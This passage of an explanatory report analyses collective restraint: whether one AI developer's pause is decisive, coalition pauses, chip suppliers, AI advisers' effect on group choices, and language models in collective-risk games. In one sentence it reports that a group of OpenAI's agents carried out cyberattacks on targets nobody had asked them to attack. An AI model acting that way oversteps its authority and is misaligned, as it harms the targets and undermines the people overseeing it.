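A group can make restraint more like a convention, even when it leaves each person worse off, by penalising people for acting differently from others. The formula from the colour experiment still works if $b$ is negative. Suppose restraint leaves each person worse off by 3 and the largest penalty is 10. The critical mass is 65%, compared with 35% for a change that benefits each person by 3. If restraint leaves each person worse off by 10 or more, there is no critical mass.

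But below 65%, the same pressure works against the people who hold back. A penalty that falls only on those who keep fishing avoids this. If the penalty rises in proportion to the share who hold back, up to the same maximum of 10, everyone does better by holding back once 30% are doing so. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were one-sided in this way because they applied to countries outside the treaty.

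Publishing the number of people who hold back is cheaper, but it can lower that number. Berger and colleagues describe a field study in which two cafeterias told customers what share of coffee was sold in reusable mugs. Mug use rose in the cafeteria where it was already fairly common and fell in the one where it was rare. Suppose 30 of 100 boat owners hold back, 12 of them only because they wrongly believe that most others do, and another 8 would hold back if they knew that as many as 30 did. After an accurate announcement, 12 owners stop holding back and 8 start, so the total falls to 26. The next announcement may discourage a few more.

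The opposite can happen too, since Berger and colleagues report that people tend to underestimate how much others do for the environment. Before publishing the figure, an organiser can ask a sample of owners how many others they think are holding back, and how many would have to hold back before they did so themselves.

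## Whether one leading AI developer's restraint is decisive

Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, whereas a fishing fleet may have hundreds of boats. How much one of these companies could slow progress by holding back depends on its replaceability, the extent to which others would do what it chose not to do. The simplest measure of replaceability here is how many months behind the next company is.

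### Who is at the frontier

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top position in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 a few weeks later.

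| Developers | Estimated gap behind the best models |
|---|---|
| Google, November 2026 | about 4 months |
| Open-weight developers | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| Chinese developers | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The last two rows are Epoch AI's own estimates. The first is a rough conversion from points to months. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, which corresponded to four months, and Gemini 4 Argon was also 8 points below the record. If progress has sped up since then, the gap in months is smaller.

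The gap also depends on the test. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a gap of up to nine months for Chinese models. Stanford HAI (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of each other in March in a ranking based on people's votes. That gap means people preferred the first company's model to the fourth's about 53% of the time. Meta was also close, as its Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index in April, about four points below OpenAI's best model that month, with overlapping margins of error.

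In late 2026 three American companies are at or near the front, with perhaps two more American companies and several Chinese ones less than a year behind. These figures mostly describe released models. A company knows how good its own unreleased models are but can only guess about its rivals'.

The leading AI developers have less of the world's computing power than their position suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. It says OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025, or less than a fifth of the total. Other companies therefore own enough chips to support another frontier developer if they chose to.

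### How many months a pause buys

Suppose developer A leads, and B, C and D are 2, 4 and 8 months behind. All four advance at the same speed, and each is considering a 12-month pause. If A pauses alone, B reaches A's present level in 2 months and carries on from there, so the frontier ends up 2 months behind where it would have been. More generally, if the leader pauses, the delay is

$$\min(T,\ \ell)$$

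where $T$ is the length of the pause and $\ell$ is how far behind the leader the closest developer that keeps going is.

| Who pauses for 12 months | Who moves the frontier next | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 2 months |
| A and B | C | 4 months |
| A, B and C | D | 8 months |
| All four | A, after the pause | 12 months |
| B, C and D, but not A | A | none |

If A, the leading developer, pauses alone, it achieves only two months of the planned twelve-month delay. An adviser who tells A that "others will just carry on" is right about the other ten months, but should add that if A refuses to pause, the other three developers can't achieve any delay.

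The number of developers that must pause depends on how much time safety researchers need. If they need six more months to make the next models safe, and less than that is useless, then A, B and C form a minimal contributing set. Each of them is decisive if the other two pause, and D is not needed. If the researchers need ten months, D becomes decisive as well. If every extra month helps about equally, there is no threshold, and A's two months are worth something even if nobody else joins.

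The next table shows how many months each developer's pause adds on average if each of the other three independently pauses with the same probability.

| Chance that each of the others pauses | A adds | B adds | C adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 2.9 |

An adviser can truthfully tell D that its pause would change almost nothing at 10%, but at 90% the same pause adds nearly three months. Only the intentions of D's rivals differ between the two rows, so an adviser who looks only at D's position in the race will get the answer wrong.

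Short pauses work differently. If A pauses for six weeks, B doesn't catch up before A resumes, so the pause delays the frontier by the full six weeks. A leader's restraint is therefore decisive for any delay shorter than its lead, and the leader stays in front by a smaller margin. But a 12-month pause by A alone would leave it in last place, 10 months behind B and 4 months behind D.

### Copying, new entrants and faster rivals

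The calculation assumes that the followers keep the same speed whatever the leader does. But some may depend on the leader, for instance by reading its research or by distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Suppose all three followers reach A's level on schedule but then advance at half speed because they have nothing left to copy. After a year, B leads but is only 5 months beyond A's old level instead of 10, so A's lone pause has delayed the frontier by 7 months. If only B slowed down, C would overtake it and the delay would be 4 months.

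Copying can also help followers catch up sooner. If B needs only one month to reach A's level and can then continue at full speed, A's pause gains one month instead of two. An adviser therefore has to ask what rivals do once they catch up, and their past catch-up speed is weak evidence of that.

A new entrant limits what a coalition can achieve. If a fifth developer is 6 months behind A and won't join, a pause by the first three delays the frontier by 6 months instead of 8, and a pause by all four delays it by 6 instead of 12. Pauses by A alone, or by A and B, are unaffected because another developer catches up before the fifth does. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. If that is right, entrants threaten the effect of a large coalition's pause more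 than that of a single company's.

B may also advance faster than before if A's customers, investors and researchers move to it. At 17% above its normal speed, B cancels the delay by the end of the year. At 25%, the frontier is by then a month further along than if A had never paused.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic has adopted a policy that relies on this reasoning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out how it handles potentially catastrophic risks from its models. The early versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, drops that commitment.

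Williams and Freund explain the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of GovAI, a research organisation. Anthropic argues that the risk depends on what all leading developers do, and that if it alone slowed down to add safeguards, less responsible companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The company still commits to some safeguards whatever its competitors do. But it now presents the more demanding ones, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing its models, as recommendations for the whole industry. It will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

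The condition about a clear lead fits the worked example, where a leader can pause without falling behind if the pause is shorter than its lead. The condition about other companies also fits, because each additional developer that joins in the right order lengthens the delay.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, said its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause unilaterally. He thought sufficient regulation was unlikely. Meeting even the existing security standard had taken great effort, and no one could yet meet the highest one. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, and conclude that being honest about constraints is better than retaining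 promises the company won't fulfil.

Delay is also expensive. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. A company that loses those months may have less money for its next model and for safety research.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) formalized the problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain speed by skimping on safety. Let $s$ be the leader's level of safety, which is also the probability of avoiding disaster if the leader wins. Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$.

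1. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below $s-\Delta$. A safe victory is worth 1 to it, so overtaking is worth about $s-\Delta$.
2. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$ to the follower, where $e$ measures how much it minds losing to this rival.
3. The follower holds back only if $s$ is at most $\Delta/e$.

With a lead of 0.2 and a follower that sees losing as no better than disaster ($e=1$), the leader can sustain a safety level of only 20%. If the follower minds losing less, with $e$ at 0.4, the leader can sustain 50%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. By adding to that knowledge, published estimates of who is ahead might make a real race more dangerous.

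The argument for keeping the lead depends heavily on the leader being more careful than its rivals. Suppose the leader, A, thinks the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it stays in front and 10% if its rival, B, takes over. A pause long enough to lose the lead is then worthwhile only if the extra time cuts the risk under B by more than five percentage points. But B may believe that it is the safer of the two, and they can't both be right. An adviser should ask for evidence of the difference in risk that does not come from the company.

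The new policy creates a further problem if every company adopts it, because each would wait for the others to strengthen their safeguards first. Williams and Freund note that the old commitment was conditional too. Its original escape clause covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent ones. Under the old rule, though, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others go first.

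If all four developers followed the old rule, they would start with strong safeguards and have no reason to drop them. Under the new rule, if none had a clear lead, all four would start with weak safeguards and wait for another to move first. Each could truthfully tell its adviser that the others were not slowing down. A conditional pledge could break that deadlock.

### The argument that others follow a leader

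The worked example counts only the direct delay. Critics of version 3.0 argue that this leaves out most of the effect of a leader's commitment. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and Williams and Freund count 11 others that have since adopted similar ones. The frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act.

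Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. They don't think Anthropic would achieve the same effect by admitting in a report that the risk is unacceptably high while justifying the release of a model. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe that the commitment to pause was binding.

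Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related argument for being in the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top" in which one company's good practices spread through competition for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in that practice. Amodei says this works better for the leading company, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

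Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, a race to the top on safety and a race to build more capable AI, and drawing others into both. If its safety standards are still far too low, spreading them may not make up for the faster progress. Amodei accepts that the race to the top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't first, which weakens the case for staying ahead whatever the consequences.

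The spread of safety frameworks is evidence that developers copy one another, but only weak evidence that rivals would follow a pause that meant giving up product launches. Publishing a document is a much smaller sacrifice, and most of the promises concerned future models. Williams and Freund themselves already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

An adviser can still calculate how much following is needed. Suppose A's lone pause would lead B to speed up by 25%, so that the frontier ends the year one month ahead of schedule. But there is some chance $x$ that B and C both join instead, which would delay it by 8 months. The pause delays the frontier on average if

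$$8x > 1 - x$$

which means $x$ must be above 1/9, or 11%. If B would not speed up, A's pause delays the frontier even when nobody follows. Much of the disagreement about lone restraint is a disagreement about this probability and about how rivals would react if they didn't join, and neither side has good data on either.

### The argument for a small coalition

If one company's restraint can gain only a couple of months, perhaps restraint by three or four could gain enough time. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, reports over 1,300 signatories. IFP found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automating AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up AI progress or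 how dangerous it would be. It still thought some preparatory action by policymakers was warranted.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay set out a plan in three parts:

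- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators matter for a coalition because a company that pauses needs to know that its rivals have really paused. The plan for companies to coordinate needed government support because, as Amodei noted, some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back.

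Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported within two days that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX among those who responded favourably. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). A September letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published urged all the leading developers to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify.

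In these replies, several of the actors whose participation matters most say they favour slowing down. But a company can favour a slowdown without signing a pledge, and it can sincerely want everyone to slow down while planning to slow down only if the others do.

#### What the companies have done

In his second essay, at the end of November, Amodei listed steps Anthropic had already taken and proposed a law to slow AI progress and make it safer. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the use of AI to speed up AI development and the overall pace of progress. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves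 as intended. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

How much this delays the frontier depends on Anthropic's lead. If the next company is two months behind, the frontier is delayed by the full six weeks. If OpenAI is level with Anthropic, as Epoch AI's index suggested in October, the frontier may not be delayed at all. But better security and alignment for Anthropic's own model are worth having whatever its rivals do, and an adviser should count that benefit separately.

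Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes to require by law. The difference makes sense if Amodei expects a long wait to work only when it binds everyone. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry.

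Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). A later version came out in November. None of these steps is a joint pause, and no company has announced one lasting a year.

#### Objections from government and about China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to the same Axios report. The phrase means that companies turn rules meant to restrain them into protection from competition. Karpf, who favours regulation, also objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

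This suspicion has some basis. In the worked example, a joint pause leaves the four developers in the same order as before, which suits A more than a follower that had hoped to overtake it. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. But a policy can benefit the leader and still reduce the risk for everyone. The suspicion is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set and check the limits. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation, and in June Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding tests of frontier models.

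The objection about China follows from the calculation. If every American developer paused for a year and Chinese developers carried on at the same speed from 7 months behind, the frontier would be delayed by 7 months. The delay would be 4 months at the smallest gap Epoch AI has recorded and the full 12 at the largest. After that, a Chinese company would be in front, which Amodei wants to avoid. The November essay calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

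In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment. An American coalition probably can't gain that much time by stopping completely, unless Chinese developers slow down once they have nobody to copy. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

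Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues instead that safety rules affect the race too little to matter, because the United States is so far ahead in computing power. This is plausible for rules that require tests and reports, but the argument doesn't extend to a 12-month pause, which is longer than the average American lead.

A small coalition is therefore the most promising of these options for a delay of a few months, and a lone leader can manage a few weeks. A delay of a year or more would probably also require the participation of Chinese developers or their government.

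### Suppliers of chips and computing power

Companies that never train a frontier model might still be decisive if developers depend on them. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The five largest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

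If one cloud company refused to rent chips for a large training run, its refusal would probably not be decisive, because the developer could go to another, although that much spare capacity may be hard to find quickly. If all five refused, or a government required them to, few developers could find a substitute. Google is a special case because it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic while renting computing power to both. If it cut them off, people would reasonably suspect that it wanted to win the race.

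Companies further up the supply chain have fewer substitutes. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia designs, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on them. If either stopped supplying its customers, no rival could take over for years. Its restraint would affect every developer at once, whether or not they agreed to pause.

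But a halt in new chips would not affect the ones already installed. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, a one-year halt in deliveries would leave the world with 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. Developers could keep training models on the chips they had and improve their methods. The halt would slow them all without stopping any of them, and its effect would build up over many months. Restraint by ASML would take even longer to affect developers, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already own.

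These suppliers also have little reason to act alone. They would lose enormous sales while everyone shared the benefit, so the decisive actor is more likely to be a government that can order them to stop. Governments already restrict sales to China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to chip supply chain disruptions, but also that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

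Export controls can make restraint by American developers more effective by keeping the next rival further behind. If controls widened China's lag from 7 months to 9, a 12-month American pause would delay the frontier by 9 months instead of 7. Controls are thus one way to reconcile a slowdown with the worry about China, and Amodei supports both policies. Anthropic argued in May that democracies already had a substantial lead in computing power and mainly needed to avoid helping China catch up. Mowshowitz says the November essay backs three bills on chips and export controls.

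Widening the lead over China can also conflict with getting China to agree to slow down. A government facing tighter chip controls may doubt that an offer to slow down together is sincere, and may spend more on making its own chips. A wider lead is enough if the plan needs only a few months, but a plan that needs years requires China's agreement, so an adviser should check whether the controls make that agreement less likely.

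## What an honest adviser can say, and what AI advisers do

An adviser who talks to only one member of a group can take the others' choices as given, but an adviser who talks to many members can't, because the advice affects what they do. When all ten drivers at a broken signal hear that somebody else will almost certainly call, the forecast stops being true. AI systems could cause the same problem on a much larger scale, since a single model may answer the same question for much of a group within a few days.

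### How many people can act on "you are not needed"

In the committee example, the proposal needs three of its five supporters to attend, the trip costs each of them 4, and passing the proposal is worth 10 to each of the five. Suppose all five plan to attend. An adviser can truthfully tell any one of them that the proposal will pass without them. The table shows what happens as more supporters hear this and stay home.

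| Supporters who follow the advice | Supporters who attend | Proposal | Total payoff to the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | passes | 30 |
| 1 | 4 | passes | 34 |
| 2 | 3 | passes | 38 |
| 3 | 2 | fails | −8 |
| 4 | 1 | fails | −4 |
| 5 | 0 | fails | 0 |

If two supporters stay home, the proposal still passes and the group avoids two pointless trips. If a third stays home, the proposal fails, and the advice turns out to be false for all three, because any one of them could have changed the result by attending.

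If four or five clients stay at home, no single one of them could have changed the result by going. So an adviser who later checks whether each client's choice mattered will find nothing wrong, even though the advice defeated the proposal. The better check is whether the proposal passed without those clients, as the adviser said it would.

Suppose 60 members of a group plan to contribute to a project that needs 50 contributors, and all 60 ask the same AI system, which advises them not to bother. If one in ten follows the advice, 54 still contribute and the project succeeds. If one in five does, only 48 contribute and it fails. In general, if $M$ people plan to contribute and the good needs $k$ contributors, at most $M-k$ of them can follow the advice without causing the project to fail.

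The share of users who follow the advice can also grow. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, so later use will change what a safety check measured at launch. The same problem arises with a group of users. Advice that was accurate when few people relied on the system may be false a year later if many more do.

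### Statements that stay true when everyone follows them

To test a forecast before announcing it, an adviser can work out what the members would do if they all believed it. Let $x$ be the announced share of contributors and $R(x)$ the share who contribute after hearing it. The forecast comes true only if

$$R(x) = x$$

which is also the condition for a point on the diagonal in Schelling's diagram. For self-interested supporters of the committee's proposal, the test gives these results:

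- "Everyone else is going" fails, because supporters who believe it stay at home.
- "Nobody else is going" passes, because everyone who believes it stays at home.
- "The first three on the list are going and the other two aren't" passes, because each of the three is decisive and the other two would waste a trip.
- "Each of the others will go with a probability of 66%" can pass if the trip costs 3, because going and staying at home are then equally good. At a cost of 4, the only common probability that passes is zero.

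A statement can pass the test and still be bad advice. "Nobody else is going" comes true if everyone believes it, but it leaves the supporters with nothing when they could have had 38 between them. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, an adviser who picks one helps choose the outcome. It is more honest to tell the supporters that the result depends on what they expect of each other, and to suggest that they name three people.

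In the linear game, by contrast, "You will get back 0.02 of the unit you contribute" is true however many of the 100 players hear it. If they are all self-interested and act on it, each ends with 1 unit instead of the 2 they would get if everyone contributed. More accurate advice wouldn't help them. The adviser could truthfully add that a binding agreement to contribute would leave all of them better off, but that doesn't give any of them a reason to contribute without one.

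An adviser with many clients can be decisive even when no single client is. Suppose a project needs 50 contributors, 30 people will contribute anyway, and 40 others ask the same adviser. If each client hears only that 30 people are contributing, a self-interested client stays out, since a 31st contribution achieves nothing. But the adviser could choose 20 clients at random and tell each of them that the project will succeed if all 20 take part, and that the other 19 have received the same message. Each is then decisive if the others comply, and the message is true. The adviser would need the clients' permission to share their plans, and they might reasonably question its right to choose contributors by lottery.

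### How people behave when they feel powerless

An adviser who tells people how likely they are to be decisive has to contend with what they already believe. *Illusions of efficacy* (Kerr, 1989) reports four experiments on how group size affects people's sense of their own influence. In the first, people correctly saw that one member's influence on a threshold good falls as the group grows. In the next two, group size made no difference to a member's influence, but people still felt more effective in smaller groups.

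In the fourth experiment, people judged the chances of the group as a whole. When a third of the members had to contribute, they generally thought smaller groups more capable of succeeding, even in conditions where the opposite was true. Group size alone is a poor guide to the chance of success, because its effect depends on how likely each member is to contribute. If each member contributes with a probability of 50%, a group of three that needs one contributor succeeds 88% of the time, and a group of 30 that needs ten succeeds 98% of the time. At 25%, the figures are 58% and 20%.

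Kerr attributes these errors to people overgeneralising from their experience of groups of different sizes. An adviser should therefore give the probability itself and explain where it comes from. One of three people named to clear a ditch is just as decisive in a village of 3,000 as in a village of seven, but will probably feel less decisive in the larger village.

People can also use feeling powerless to justify refusing to cooperate, a possibility that Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1997) examine in *and besides, I probably couldn't have made a difference anyway*.

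#### An experiment with mice and money

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested what people do when they can tell themselves that somebody else will do the harm anyway. Participants could receive 10 euros by agreeing to the killing of a healthy young mouse, after watching a video of how it would die. In one version, 124 people each decided alone about one mouse. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight, and if at least one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. (Laboratories had bred the mice for research and would otherwise have killed them all, so the experiment saved some. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

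A significantly larger share of people took the money in the groups, although a decisive refusal there would have saved eight mice instead of one. Every mouse in the group version died, which is less striking than it sounds because one person taking the money was enough to kill all eight. Even if only 30% of people took the money, 94% of groups would contain at least one person who did. The larger share of people who took the money is better evidence that the group setting changed behaviour.

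Suppose a participant would give up 20 euros to save a mouse. Someone like that refuses the money when deciding alone. In a group, if each of the other seven refuses with probability $r$, refusing is worthwhile only if

$$8 \times 20 \times r^7 > 10$$

which requires $r$ to be above 67%. If eight such people trust each other to refuse, all the mice live. If they each think the others are as likely as not to take the money, the chance that all seven others refuse is below 1%, so everybody takes it. "Somebody else will do it anyway" is then a self-fulfilling forecast, and eight people who all wanted to save the mice have killed them.

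Falk and colleagues call this reasoning replacement logic. Participants who thought they were more likely to be decisive were less likely to choose the killing. They stated that belief just after deciding, so some may have been making excuses. A second experiment, in which participants chose between taking 10 euros and giving 15 to a charity for children with cancer, gives some evidence against that explanation. The researchers asked uninvolved observers, who had nothing to excuse, to predict the results, and their beliefs were very similar to the participants'.

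People in the charity experiment also made more selfish choices in groups. When they made the same decision a second time, those in groups became more selfish, while those who decided alone did not, on average. In groups whose members chose in turn, almost nobody donated after learning that an earlier member had taken the money.

These effects are much larger than those in the experiments that told voters a race was close. One likely reason is that beliefs changed more. A voter's chance of being decisive is tiny whether or not the race is close, whereas a participant in a group of eight might think a refusal was almost certain to work or almost certain to fail.

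People use replacement logic outside the laboratory too. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would quickly take its place. An adviser can check such a claim by asking who would replace the sales, how soon and how completely. If eight suppliers all ask the same adviser, it also has to consider whether its answer will persuade each of them to keep selling. Some clients won't need the forecast, because someone who refuses on principle to take part in a killing has a reason to refuse even if the mice will die anyway.

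### Language models in a collective-risk game

AI systems increasingly act for people as well as advising them, so it matters whether they respond when their own contribution is decisive. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran Milinski and colleagues' collective-risk game 3,950 times with five language models. Six players start with 40 units each. They risk losing whatever they keep unless together they put 120 units into a pool over ten rounds, or 20 each if split equally. The group does best by contributing nothing when the risk of loss is below 50%, and by contributing exactly 120 when it is above.

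In 550 of the games, six copies of one model played together at risks from 0 to 100%. Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four models also contributed at zero risk, where contributing costs the player money and helps nobody.

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target, all risks | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
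|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

The success rates are misleading on their own. Grok 4.20 always reached the target but kept contributing long after that, so it ended with very little. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last round, so nearly all its groups failed.

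That last payment can be worth a great deal. A player who has paid 18 units has 22 left. If the pool needs 2 more units from every player, each player's payment is decisive as long as the others pay. At a risk of 90%, a player who pays is certain to keep 20 units, while one who doesn't has a 10% chance of keeping 22, an expected 2.2. Qwen3-235B skipped the last payment about as often when the group needed it as when the others' payments were enough.

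#### Correct answers without matching choices

Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, in separate calls during some games, whether paying 2 every round and reaching the target had a higher average payoff than paying nothing and missing it. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models usually answered correctly, and their answers shifted with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

A very cautious player might know that paying nothing has the higher average payoff and still pay to avoid any chance of losing everything. Caution can't explain the contributions made when there was no risk, but the separate questions did not cover that case. Either way, a model that gives good advice about a threshold game may not follow it when playing for somebody.

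The standard prompt said that the group "must" reach the target but did not say what individual players should aim for. Most of the contributions at zero risk remained after the moral language was removed. When the prompt also said that only the player's own cash mattered, the average contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but both still paid an equal share when the risk was only 10%. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model to move from a small contribution at low risk (7.7 units at 10%) to an equal share at high risk (20.1 at 90%). Anyone who delegates to such a model should state their aims and test whether it acts on them at different levels of risk.

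#### Play with other partners

In 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners, who always paid nothing, always paid 2, always paid 4, or copied the group. The models made the most profitable choices throughout in only 186 games, and in all 186 that meant paying an equal share. The equal share was a best choice in 300 games, so a player that always paid it would have made the most profitable choices in more games than the models did.

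When the partners always paid nothing, the target was out of reach, and when they always paid 4, they reached it without help. No model kept all its money in either case. The models were not told that their partners followed a script, so some early payments may have been reasonable tests of the partners' behavior. But after generous partners had secured the target, Grok 4.20 paid another 16 units on average and Qwen3-235B paid 8. The other three models almost always stopped paying at that point. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the waste.

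Mixed groups failed for a different reason. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Six equal shares add up to exactly the target of 120, so one missing payment made the group fail. Groups of models that normally paid more could still reach the target with one payment missing.

Huynh and colleagues then modelled what would happen if players copied whichever model earned more. Within any one game, the player who pays least earns most, so in a population of six, copying favoured Qwen3-235B. At a risk of 90%, groups chosen this way would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model were picked at random. In populations of 30, where groups mixed, copying instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. A company that chooses its AI agents by comparing earnings within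 one group could therefore end up with agents that make groups more likely to miss the target.

Companies might plausibly run the five models in large numbers, and each maker except perhaps Qwen's had stronger models. But better reasoning may not remove the problem, since Huynh and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models free ride more in public goods games.

### How wording and information change the result

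An AI adviser's answer may depend as much on how the client words the question as on the game itself. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to choose between two options in a vote by everyone alive. Everyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B survive only if at least half of the population chooses B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the wording stressed that A is safe, and in 68.8% when it stressed that everyone survives if a majority chooses B, with 20 trials per model for each wording. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's rose only from 25% to 35%.

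Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice, but it is hard to see what it achieves. If everyone chooses A, everyone survives, and B protects only the people who chose B. An honest adviser could therefore tell everyone to choose A, and the advice would remain true however many people followed it. If half the population asked these models with one wording and half with the other, and everyone copied the answers, about 37% would choose B. That is too few, so all of them would die. The models were answering for themselves as imaginary voters, not advising anyone, but the example shows how much harm an adviser could do if its answers depended on wording.

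Telling everyone what the others have done can also make the group worse off. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small open model play six games for 20 rounds. They varied how many of the others' past choices each copy could see, from none to all. In games where the copies' incentives broadly matched the group's, more information helped or made no difference. In the three games with free riding or crowding, including one with a contribution threshold, it tended to reduce the group's total payoff. In an ordinary public goods game, the group did best when the copies had no information about individual members.

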